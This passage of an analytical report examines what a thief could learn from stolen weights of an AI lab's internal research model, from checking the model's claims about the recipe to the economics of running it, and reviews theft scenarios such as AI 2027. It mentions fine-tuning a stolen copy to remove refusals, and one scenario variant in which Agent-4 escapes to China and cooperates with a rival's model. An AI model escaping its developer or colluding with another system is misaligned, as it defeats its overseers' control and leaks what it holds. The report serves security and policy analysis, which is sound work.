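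The thief would also need questions with known answers to train the probe. Gekhman and colleagues used about 2,000, covering the same subjects as the test. Farquhar and colleagues tried a similar classifier, which scored 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. A thief could train a probe on published facts about AI research, but it might not work as well on facts the model had learned from a few private documents.

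### Was the text in the training data?

Another kind of test measures how well the model predicts a text to judge whether the text was in its training data. This can work even for passages the model cannot reproduce.

A test for exact wording is much less informative when applied to an answer the stolen model has just written, because the model will usually give its own output a high probability whether or not it has seen those words before. The thief would learn more by comparing several versions of the claim, as with the exponents of the learning-rate rule. A fact that the model inferred from many files without reading it in any of them would probably fail the test.

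A text in the training data can also be false or obsolete. Labs write proposals they never adopt. Some might also plant errors on purpose. RAND lists "deliberate misinformation", also called canary traps, among the measures for the fourth of its five security levels, which is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe planting unique, slightly altered versions of training recipes, parameter settings or internal documents and watching for them outside the company. If one turns up, the company can tell which person or group leaked it.

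RAND proposes canary traps for tracing leaks, but a false setting planted as a canary would also mislead a thief if it got into a research model's training data. The model would have learned it in the same way as a true setting, so agreement, probes and training-data tests could all support it. The model would also give the false setting to the lab's own engineers, which is a good reason to keep such canaries out of the training data. A lab could instead plant a harmless false detail only in the training data, where no employee would act on it. If a rival later used that detail, the lab would have a clue that the leak came through the model.

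### How many of the surviving claims are true

Even a fairly good check passes many false claims if most of the claims were false to begin with. Suppose the stolen model makes 50 claims about the example lab's recipe and 15 are true. The thief's consistency check passes 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, roughly matching semantic entropy's performance in the 2024 tests. On average, 12 true claims (0.8 × 15) and 10.5 false ones (0.3 × 35) pass, so about 53% of the claims that pass are true.

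The result depends heavily on the base rate, b, which is the share of claims that were true before the check:

share true after the check = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.3(1 − b))

| True claims among the 50 | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Share of passing claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 13.5 | 23% |
| 15 | 12 | 10.5 | 53% |
| 25 | 20 | 7.5 | 73% |
| 35 | 28 | 4.5 | 86% |

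The lab's usual settings, which appear in thousands of files, might belong near the bottom of the table, while its reasons for dropping failed approaches might belong near the top. The check could therefore be good enough for one part of the recipe and nearly useless for another. It also makes the thief discard some true claims, three of the 15 in the second row.

A second check with the same accuracy would raise 53% to about 75%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Rewording the question is not an independent check if the model always gives the square-root rule.

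The thief doesn't know the base rate, b, but could estimate it from the check's error rates. The share of claims that pass is 0.3 + 0.5b, so a pass rate of 45% implies a base rate of 30%. With only 50 claims, chance alone would make this estimate uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction. The thief would have to measure the error rates on questions with known answers. The stolen weight file could supply some of these answers, such as the number of layers and the shapes of the tensors, but the lab's documents mention such facts so often that the check would probably look more reliable on them than it is on the real secrets.

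### Testing the claims by experiment

A rival mostly cares whether a method works, and it can test that by experiment without knowing whether the lab really used the method. An invented idea that improves the rival's model is as useful to it as a stolen one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out, and a thief needs the same things to test it.

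The cost of testing varies a lot between the six parts. The entries below are rough judgements about the example lab.

| Part of the recipe | Cheap test | What may show only at full scale |
|---|---|---|
| Attention variant | Train two small models, one with the change and one without | Benefits that appear only in very large networks or on very long inputs |
| Data-mixture proportions | Train small models on several mixtures | Whether the best mixture changes with size |
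| Learning-rate scaling rule | Almost none | The exponent, and whether a large run stays stable |
| Reward design | Train a small model on a few hundred coding tasks | Shortcuts that only a very capable model finds |
| Private training library | Run the recovered functions on a few chips | Faults in communication between thousands of chips |
| List of failed approaches | Repeat the experiments that failed at small scale | Ideas that work in small models and fail in large ones |

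A thief could realistically test the data mixture at small scale, as Google did for its engineering model. The learning-rate rule is the hardest to test because it nearly matches the public one at small sizes. At a width of 2,048 the two differ by about 15%, which is less than the variation between the lab's own engineers, and only a network about as wide as the lab's largest would show the difference clearly. If the public rule's higher rate made training unstable early on, a small part of a full run might be enough.

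A list of claims that is only about half right can still save a rival a lot of work. Suppose that one in ten of the rival's own ideas works, and that every true claim describes a method that would also work for the rival. Testing the 22 or 23 claims that passed the check would then yield about 12 working methods. Finding 12 without the list would take about 120 experiments. The value of this saving depends on the cost of each experiment, and it would be smaller if many of the lab's methods suited only its own chips and data.

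A list of failed approaches helps a rival by letting it skip experiments. Suppose the rival skips all 22 or 23 ideas that passed the check as failures, and about half of those entries are false. If one in ten of the falsely listed ideas would have worked, the rival misses about one good idea and avoids more than 20 experiments. That is still worthwhile if it takes about ten experiments to find an idea that works. It would not be worthwhile if the model tended to invent failures for promising ideas, for example because published papers had reported poor results from weak versions of them.

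### What the developer can measure

The developer can find out what the stolen model reveals much more easily than the thief can, because it has the same weights and knows the correct answers. After a theft, it could write questions from its own documents, ask its own copy of the model, and count the correct answers. It could use about ten wordings per question, following Kim and colleagues, and train a probe on thousands of questions about its own work, which a thief could not write.

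The measurement would need to cover what a thief would do, including fine-tuning the copy to remove refusals. It would also need a comparison model that was not trained on the internal data, since a correct answer that any model could guess provides no new information. The lab should count wrong answers as well as right ones. A thief would have much more testing to do with a model that makes 50 claims, 15 of them true, than with one that gives only those 15 and answers "I don't know" to the other questions.

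Such a measurement gives a minimum for what the thief could recover. Kim and colleagues note that trying more versions of a question can only move it from "the model can't answer" to "the model can", because later failures don't cancel a correct answer. A thief with months to spend may find a prompt that the developer didn't try. The developer may also fail to ask about some facts, although it could reduce this risk by having a language model write questions from every document in the training set.

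No developer appears to have published a measurement of this kind. A lab could run one before any theft, when it could still remove the most exposed documents and retrain the model. After a theft, it could only use the results to decide which of its methods to assume a rival has.

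## Is a stolen research model a working copy of the lab's research capacity?

A thief could use the stolen model to do research instead of asking it about the lab's recipe. An internal research model applies what it learned whenever it writes a configuration file or picks an experiment, so a rival might benefit from the recipe without seeing it written down. Banerjee thinks using stolen weights this way has decent value. In his example, a lab's unreleased model makes its AI research five times as fast, and a lagging country steals the model and speeds up its own research by the same factor.

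The argument that a stolen model is a working copy of the lab's research capacity has three premises: the model does a large share of the lab's research, it works about as well outside the lab, and the thief has enough chips to run many copies and the experiments they propose.

### How much of the research models do

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, the model "leads" the work, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude leads 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

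About two-thirds of the work was therefore at AL3, where the model does large parts of a task under close human direction. A thief who copied such a model would need people who could direct it that closely. Anthropic made these ratings itself, from internal records such as Slack messages. Also, a model that leads a quarter of the work may account for much more or much less than a quarter of the progress.

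OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. However, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

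Neither company's figures measure how much faster the research goes. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a higher estimate from Anthropic staff of about four times, which they think is very likely too high, and a self-reported speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times in a wider survey of technical workers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Banerjee's factor of five is higher than any of these estimates.

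### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could handle a whole research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips. They then asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the results as conference submissions.

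The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help on the engineering. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, unconvincing tests. They spent less than half their model budget and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats. When the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the new run failed in nearly all the same ways.

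Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of a lab's progress depends on open questions like these. Agents have beaten human experts at some tasks with a measurable target, such as making a small model train faster, and a lab has many such tasks.

An internal research model might do better where these agents failed. A lab's records show which ideas its researchers pursued, which they dropped, and how much they tested before deciding, so training on them might teach a model some of that judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report an encouraging figure from Anthropic, which found that its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. The figure doesn't show whether the model improved by learning from Anthropic's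 records or by becoming more capable in general.

### Whether the gains compound

If a model's contribution to research were large enough, each improvement would speed up the next, and a thief could start the same process with one copy. Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and require that

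return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They estimate the first term at about 1 and the third at about 6.5 (with algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale), so the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Even if the fourfold speed-up were real and had come entirely from those 16 points, each point would have added only about 9%, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. With a twofold speed-up, each point would have added about 4.4%. On these figures, a stolen copy would not start a process that keeps accelerating by itself, and the thief would still need to add chips and people.

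The estimate is rough, and the threshold may be getting closer. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI says the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. In a 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who also co-wrote the paper, list bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

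### What stays at the lab

The weights are only one part of the system that does the research. The other parts remain on the lab's servers or in its offices.

| Left behind | What it contributes | What the thief can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tools, memory and a way to start runs | A general-purpose harness |
| Training library and cluster | The system the model learned to operate | The thief's own software and chips |
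| Data and reinforcement learning tasks | Material for training the next model | Public data, or new data at a cost |
| Evaluation sets | A way to see whether a change helped | Public tests, which may miss small gains |
| Experiment history | A record of what the lab has already tried | Whatever the model remembers |
| Colleagues | Direction, correction and the choice of goals | Staff who don't know the lab's methods |

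Models seem to keep their general engineering skill outside the lab that built them. Kirgis and colleagues ran agents in a general-purpose harness on rented machines, and the agents overcame every obstacle except one bug in the harness. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents were public models that hadn't been trained on a particular AI lab's private systems.

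Skill with the lab's own systems would be less useful to a thief, who doesn't have those systems. OpenAI's researchers report that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Teams that used to hold office hours for this purpose have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. OpenAI does not say how much of the skill comes from training and how much from tools that let the agents read the code and its documentation.

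No published study appears to measure how much worse a model tuned to one company's codebase performs in another. The stolen model's errors would probably reflect the lab's conventions. If asked to start a training run, the example lab's model would write a script that loads "kestrel" and other private modules, and the script would fail at the first import. The thief could tell the model which library to use, or fine-tune it on their own code. Instructions would correct the module names, but the model might still choose settings that suit the lab's chips and network.

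Fine-tuning the stolen model on a new codebase could weaken what it learned from the lab, as happened to StarCoder2's recall of older code. A thief could avoid this loss by keeping an unmodified copy to question about the recipe and fine-tuning a second copy for daily work.

Data could be the most important thing the thief lacks. Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, from better filtering of pretraining text to expensive datasets for post-training. If that is right, much of the lab's advantage is in datasets and practice tasks that the weights do not contain. A capable model can help write new ones, but the thief would still have to pay to rebuild them.

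A thief would get the model without the colleagues who correct it, and that loss is easy to underrate. When an agent at OpenAI goes wrong on a task of several hours, someone who knows the project corrects it. The thief's staff would have to correct a model that follows another company's habits, and they couldn't always tell a useful habit from a mistake.

### Chips for copies and chips for experiments

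In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would use $600,000 a day. A thief with its own chips would pay less than customers, but would have to take those chips from other work.

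Research also needs chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that the company's growing use of AI in development points towards a system that could design its own successor, but only if the trend goes far enough and "given enough compute", and that this outcome is not inevitable.

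Researchers disagree about whether AI progress is limited more by computing power or by ideas. Those who think computing power is the limit expect more and better researchers mainly to lengthen the queue for experiments. OpenAI calls computing power a gating factor and expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The company's experience in August 2026 supports this view. It restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59.2% in the following week. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments ready, although OpenAI's figures don't show how valuable those were.

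On the other view, good judgement can replace some of the experiments, because a better researcher needs fewer attempts. Cunningham and colleagues review one study that tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing, but it was inconclusive. They suggest that labs give teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

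People may limit the pace of AI research for now. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post on the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that many kinds of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, with more repetition and waste as a lab adds agents and computing. Experts at a 2025 workshop, summarised in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, disagreed about whether the use of AI in research is a sign that full automation is coming or an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

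### Two thieves with the same weights

A simple calculation shows how much the thief's own chips matter. Let E be the computing used for experiments and W the amount of research work, whether people or models do it, and suppose that

research effort = E^(2/3) × W^(1/3)

The exponents follow a rule that Cunningham and colleagues use. If a lab spends efficiently, the share of its budget that it spends on an input equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input rises by 1%. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models.

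The other numbers are invented. The victim has 1,000 researchers and 100 units of computing, and one unit runs enough agents to do the work of 80 researchers. The victim then does best by using 25 units for agents and 75 for experiments, which gives it the work of 3,000 researchers. The example treats 3.1 agent-workdays as worth about two human workdays, which is generous to the agents when people have to step in so often.

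Both thieves also have 1,000 researchers, as skilled as the victim's. One has as much computing power as the victim and the other has a tenth as much.

| | Units for experiments | Research work | Effort (victim = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal computing, before the theft | 100 | 1,000 | 84 |
| Equal computing, with the stolen model | 75 | 3,000 | 100 |
| A tenth of the computing, before the theft | 10 | 1,000 | 18 |
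| A tenth of the computing, with a quarter of it running the stolen model | 7.5 | 1,200 | 16 |

The thief with equal computing gains 19% and catches up with the victim. The smaller thief loses 12% by copying the victim's split, because its 1,000 researchers already have more ideas than its chips can test, and using computing for agents makes the shortage worse. If computing and research work replace each other less easily than the formula assumes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1), the thief with equal computing gains 50% and the smaller one loses 20%.

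The number of researchers matters too. With only ten people and a tenth of the victim's computing, the smaller thief would do best to put about a third of its chips into agents, which would raise its effort from about 4% of the victim's to 9%. The model is therefore most useful as a workforce to a thief with chips but few skilled researchers. All these gains would be smaller if the thief already used good open-weight models for part of the work.

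The formula counts the model as extra labour and leaves out any information it absorbed about the lab's methods. Suppose that experiments the stolen model recommends are worth twice as much as those the thief would have chosen. That would raise either thief's effort by 59% (2^(2/3) is 1.59), and choosing experiments takes very little computing. So a thief with few chips has more to gain from the model's choice of experiments than from its labour, and for that thief the capacity argument depends on how much of the recipe the model absorbed.

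Some of a stolen model's research judgement would not suit a thief with much less computing power, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that better methods cut the computing needed for pretraining by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Over two years, those rates compound to 6.25 and 2.25. A method a leading lab developed for its largest runs may therefore do little for a rival that can afford only a tenth of the chips.

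### How the copy ages

A stolen model can do the same work a year after the theft as on the first day, but the victim will have moved on. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, and that developers use four to five times as much computing for training each year. Together these have the same effect as 12 to 15 times as much computing. With their figure of 6.5 index points per unit of logarithm, the victim's best model would gain 16 to 18 points in a year. (Most of the underlying data end in 2024, so the current pace may differ.)

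Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about a year older than Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released the older model, estimates of how much AI sped up engineers were not clearly above zero. A year-old copy might therefore be a poor research assistant by current standards, and its advice would reflect methods that the lab may have replaced.

A thief could try to keep the copy current by training it on its own results. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of self-improvement methods, covers training a model on data it generates. In one common version, the model attempts many tasks, a program keeps the successful attempts, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them. The thief could do this with real work, such as training runs that converged and bugs that the model fixed, which would also teach it the new codebase.

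Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result. Research judgement is harder to score, although a model might help. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers criticised the agents' two papers for many of the same faults that human graders found later. A reliable AI reviewer could supply the scores for training. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

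*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop between AI and AI research with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and below 1 the effect dies away. The number depends on how strong the feedback from AI to research is relative to how quickly further progress becomes harder. For a thief who only fine-tunes an old copy, the number would probably be below 1, because the easy improvements run out and the underlying pretrained model stays the same.

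Going further means pretraining a successor. The thief with equal computing could do this, using the stolen model to help with the research until the new one is ready. If the smaller thief can use only a tenth as much computing as the victim for a training run, and the computing used in such runs grows four to five times a year, it is about a year and a half behind. The stolen model may be better than anything it could train itself in that time. It could also steal the next version. Banerjee suggests that a thief might have only one chance, because the lab would tighten its security after the first theft, though he wouldn't be surprised if there were many.

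## How do published forecasts and scenarios describe such a theft?

Forecasters who describe a rival stealing an AI research model treat the stolen model mainly as a workforce. In the most detailed account, the thief gets the developer's research recipe separately, from spies.

### Aschenbrenner's weights and secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he argues that AI companies must protect both their model weights and their algorithmic secrets from China, and that the secrets need strong protection years before the weights do.

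He thinks the value of stolen weights depends on what the model can do. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 "without the underlying recipe" would not do much for the Chinese government, but that stealing a model that could do AI research by itself would. He worries most that China will steal such a model just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development. China could then automate its research even if it had been far behind, and any American lead would disappear.

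The secrets matter sooner because companies were already developing the methods that later systems would need. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. At that rate, a two-year lead would be equivalent to having ten times as much computing, and a four-year lead to a hundred times, which matches the range he gives. He also expected companies to run short of text to train on, so a rival without the newest methods could not catch up just by adding chips.

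He predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by about mid-2026. Outsiders can't easily check this prediction, because a thief can copy know-how without leaving a public trace.

Aschenbrenner's division between weights and secrets works if the weights don't contain the secrets, which was a reasonable assumption for GPT-4. It works less well for a research model that can state part of the recipe, because the company would have to secure the weights as early as the secrets, without the extra years he allows. His worst case doesn't depend on whether the model can state the recipe, because the stolen model would find new methods for the thief. The thief would need enough chips to test them, and Aschenbrenner expects that China may be able to build larger computing clusters than the United States.

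### The theft of Agent-2

The most detailed account is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), a month-by-month story about two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's executives start to worry more about security in early 2026, when their model Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. Before then, the worst outcome was a leak of secrets. Now China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% if it stole Agent-1's weights. The scenario therefore treats a stolen model as research capacity, and the thief gains almost as much from it as the developer does.

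In the scenario, China's intelligence agencies think they can probably steal the weights only once, so the leadership has to choose between taking Agent-1 and waiting for something better, and it decides to wait. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which it keeps for internal use and which can triple the pace of its algorithmic progress.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 continuously, updating its weights every day on data that the previous day's version generated. It also pays people to record themselves doing long tasks, and uses reinforcement learning on video games, coding challenges and research tasks. The daily updating is the online learning that Banerjee named as one of his exceptions, although the scenario doesn't list OpenBrain's memos or experiment records among the training data.

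With daily updates, a stolen copy of Agent-2 could contain traces of work from the week of the theft, whereas a model trained only once would contain nothing from after its training. The copy would probably have trouble stating results only a few days old, because they would have appeared in few documents and few wordings.

In AI 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model in February 2027 with an insider's help, and OpenBrain's monitoring detects the transfer. Kokotajlo and colleagues think Chinese intelligence would by then have followed OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years and occasionally stolen code, because both are much easier to get than weights. China would therefore have much of the recipe before it had the model. Russia's spies also collect secrets from American AI companies, but Russia can make little use of them because it has no notable AI project.

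DeepCent first uses Agent-2 for engineering. It has about half as much computing power as OpenBrain, spread over several kinds of chips that are hard to combine. With Agent-2's help, it is using them almost as efficiently as American companies within about a month. By August it has also post-trained the stolen weights. It is two months behind OpenBrain, compared with six months in mid-2026.

Romeo Dean, one of the team, gives the speed-ups behind the story as multipliers in an appendix to the accompanying *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025). A multiplier of 4 means a company makes algorithmic progress four times as fast as it would without AI.

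| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's multiplier | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent's multiplier | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| DeepCent's as a share of OpenBrain's | 75% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

On these figures, the theft lets DeepCent keep pace for a few months, after which it falls behind. Its multiplier of 4 in April is surprisingly high. Under the formula used earlier to compare two thieves, a thief with half the victim's computing and the same number of researchers would get a speed-up of about 2.4 from a model that gave the victim 3, because the speed-up is multiplied by roughly the cube root of a half. Agent-2 may have improved between January and the theft. If it didn't, DeepCent must have improved it a lot in two months, which would have required good post-training methods as well as the weights.

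Any recipe that Agent-2 had absorbed would have gone out of date quickly. In March, a month after the theft, OpenBrain makes the two breakthroughs that lead to Agent-3, and the stolen copy could contain at most some early work on them. China learns about Agent-3's design and the plans for Agent-4 from its last spy inside the company, whom the Americans catch in August.

The story also includes something like the example lab's list of failed approaches. In June, when OpenBrain's researchers suggest an idea, the AIs often reply immediately that they tested it thoroughly three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. That knowledge may not be in the weights, because Agent-3 has a long-term memory that copies can share across a company. A thief would have to take that memory separately.

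### Why there is no second theft

In *AI 2027*, China never steals Agent-3 or Agent-4. According to a footnote, Agent-3 is a file of about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections after the first theft, so copying the file out would take more than three months. The company still can't rule out a top-priority operation by a state, but American intelligence agencies are confident that they would at least know about one in advance.

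One author has since said, in an online discussion of the scenario, that a later theft was very plausible and that the choice was a toss-up. He recalled that the team included only one theft mainly because the government could quickly make another one harder and slower, and because DeepCent was only two or three months behind and so had less to gain. He also mentioned the team's uncertain assumption that sabotage by the two sides would roughly cancel out.

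A researcher who commented on a draft of the scenario now thinks that China would probably have stolen the weights of Agent-3 or Agent-4 too. He has become less optimistic about upload limits because developers are moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and because thieves may be able to compress a model more than he had expected. For example, if an upload limit made stealing 10 terabytes take 90 days, stealing a version compressed to a fifth of that size would take 18 days. He still thinks there might be only one theft, because AI progress in the scenario is so fast that it leaves little time for operations that take months.

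The same researcher thinks that Dean's forecast overlooks distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A rival could use it to reproduce some of what OpenBrain's model had learned through reinforcement learning, without stealing the file. He doesn't expect this to change the forecast much.

The story has only one theft partly because OpenBrain notices it. At a workshop in January 2025, ten participants gave an average 47% chance that the US government would discover such a theft within a month, and Dean raised this for the story. If nobody had noticed, OpenBrain would have had less reason to close its connections, and China could have stolen Agent-3 as well.

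### Dean's separate ratings for weights and secrets

RAND's five security levels correspond to five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Dean rates protection of weights and protection of secrets separately. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of that class from stealing its frontier model in under two months.

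For secrets, he imagines ranking everything the company learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes of plain text, perhaps 1,700 words. The company reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping that level's class of attacker from getting more than one kilobyte, or about 170 words. The example lab's learning-rate rule would fit easily into that space, but its training library would not.

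The table shows his forecast for OpenBrain. The last two rows cover people with access to more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes from the past month.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Level for secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| People with access to recent secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
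| Of these, people leaking them | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The main step to level 3 for weights is restricting the fast connections out of data centres. Dean expected companies to do this in 2026, once their models were speeding up research enough to be worth protecting. He allowed about a year to go from level 3 to level 5, with a lot of government help.

Secrets are harder to protect than weights because so little has to leak. Dean says stealing them takes about a million times less bandwidth, but his own figures, one kilobyte against two terabytes a month, give a ratio of about two billion. Many employees could also reproduce secrets from memory. In the forecast, OpenBrain improves its protection of secrets mainly by cutting the number of people who know them, which it can do because AI has taken over much of the research. The text dates the last step, level 5 for secrets, to 2028, while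 the appendix dates it to December 2027.

At every date in the table, OpenBrain protects its weights at least as well as its secrets. A spy who could take the weights could therefore usually have taken the newest secrets more easily by another route, as Banerjee also suspects. In this forecast, a research model that could state the recipe would give the thief little extra help with the most valuable 10 kilobytes. It might help more with material the measure leaves out, such as years of older results and long lists of settings, which would be too much for a spy to memorise.

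Dean's count of people with access also leaves out the models. The count falls from 2,000 to 100 as AI does more of the research, but a model trained on that research would hold traces of work that the company by then hides from nearly all its staff. This omission doesn't undermine his ratings for secrets, because he rates the weights at least as highly.

### Revisions since 2025

In July 2025, after publication, the team moved its median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply, and in the story it arrives a month after the theft. In a note added to the web version in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and that its median estimates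 were somewhat later.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events. In a related comment, one of the project's authors wrote that the scenario had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its study in which AI tools slowed developers down. He thought that by late 2025 the speed-up was about as large as the team had assumed for early 2025.

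The real speed-up was therefore somewhat less than a year behind the story. If the rest of the story slipped by the same amount, China would steal an Agent-2 around the end of 2027. But the delay need not be uniform, and the gap may have narrowed since. Dean's multipliers were 1.3 for December 2025 and 2 for December 2026, and the speed-up Anthropic reported in August 2026, still below 2, fits between them. The grading covers 2025, when nobody steals any weights in the story, so it isn't a test of the predicted theft.

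### Other scenarios and exercises

The team also runs a tabletop exercise in which players play governments and companies. According to its description, the exercise begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the AI's weights and is running its own version. Read literally, this is a more damaging theft than the one in the scenario, where the superhuman coder is Agent-3 and China never gets it. The designers start there because it is the last moment in the scenario that feels to them anything like a robust prediction.

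In a variation on the scenario that circulated online, Agent-4 escapes to China in what looks like a theft and cooperates with DeepCent's own model. A model cooperating in this way could volunteer information about its developer, so confidentiality training would offer no protection, though some of that information could be confabulated.

In its two published scenarios for American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic instead attributes China's ability to stay close to evasion of chip export controls and to distillation attacks. It argues that action on both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A company's research models are much less exposed to distillation if only its own staff can use them.

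| | What China takes | When | How the recipe reaches China | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's worst case | Weights of a model that automates AI research | Just before an intelligence explosion | Separate leaks, already under way in 2024 | The American lead vanishes |
| *AI 2027* | Weights of Agent-2, once | February 2027 | Spies, before and after the theft | DeepCent goes from six months behind to two |
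| Tabletop exercise | Weights of a superhuman coder | By April 2027 | The starting position mentions only weights | Research speeds up on both sides |

### Which assumptions rest on evidence

The best-supported assumption is that secrets are easier to steal than weights, although this is less true of large parts of a recipe, such as a training library.

The assumption that a state could steal frontier weights rests on expert opinion. In a poll at an AI security workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely do so before 2030. They had chosen to attend, so they may have been more worried than other specialists. Dean's starting figure of five leaking employees in a thousand is roughly the rate of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. That is real evidence, but it comes from a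 single project in the 1940s.

Companies now report figures for AI's contribution to research, but the scenario's speed-up multipliers for 2027 extrapolate far beyond them. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the team relied partly on a survey of AI researchers about how much faster their work would go with many AI assistants but no extra computing. Most answered somewhat faster. That is weak support for a multiplier of 25, and the thief in the scenario has even less computing than the victim.

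Alexander also says the team assumed that the best open-weight models would stay a year or two behind the leading companies. A smaller gap would reduce the value of the theft. DeepCent's own models are about six months behind before it steals Agent-2.

AI 2027 more or less acknowledges that the date and the number of thefts are story choices. The way DeepCent gets OpenBrain's research recipe is also a story choice. Through September 2027, just before the story splits into its two endings, DeepCent runs Agent-2 and trains it further but never tries to learn OpenBrain's methods from it, and it has little need to because it has had spies inside OpenBrain for years. A thief without spies would have a much stronger reason to try, but these scenarios don't include one.

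## How much more is such a model worth to a spy than ordinary frontier weights?

An intelligence service could try to steal an internal research model or the weights of a model the developer already sells. Either would give it a capable system to run, but the research model might also contain part of the developer's recipe, which RAND treats as a different kind of asset.

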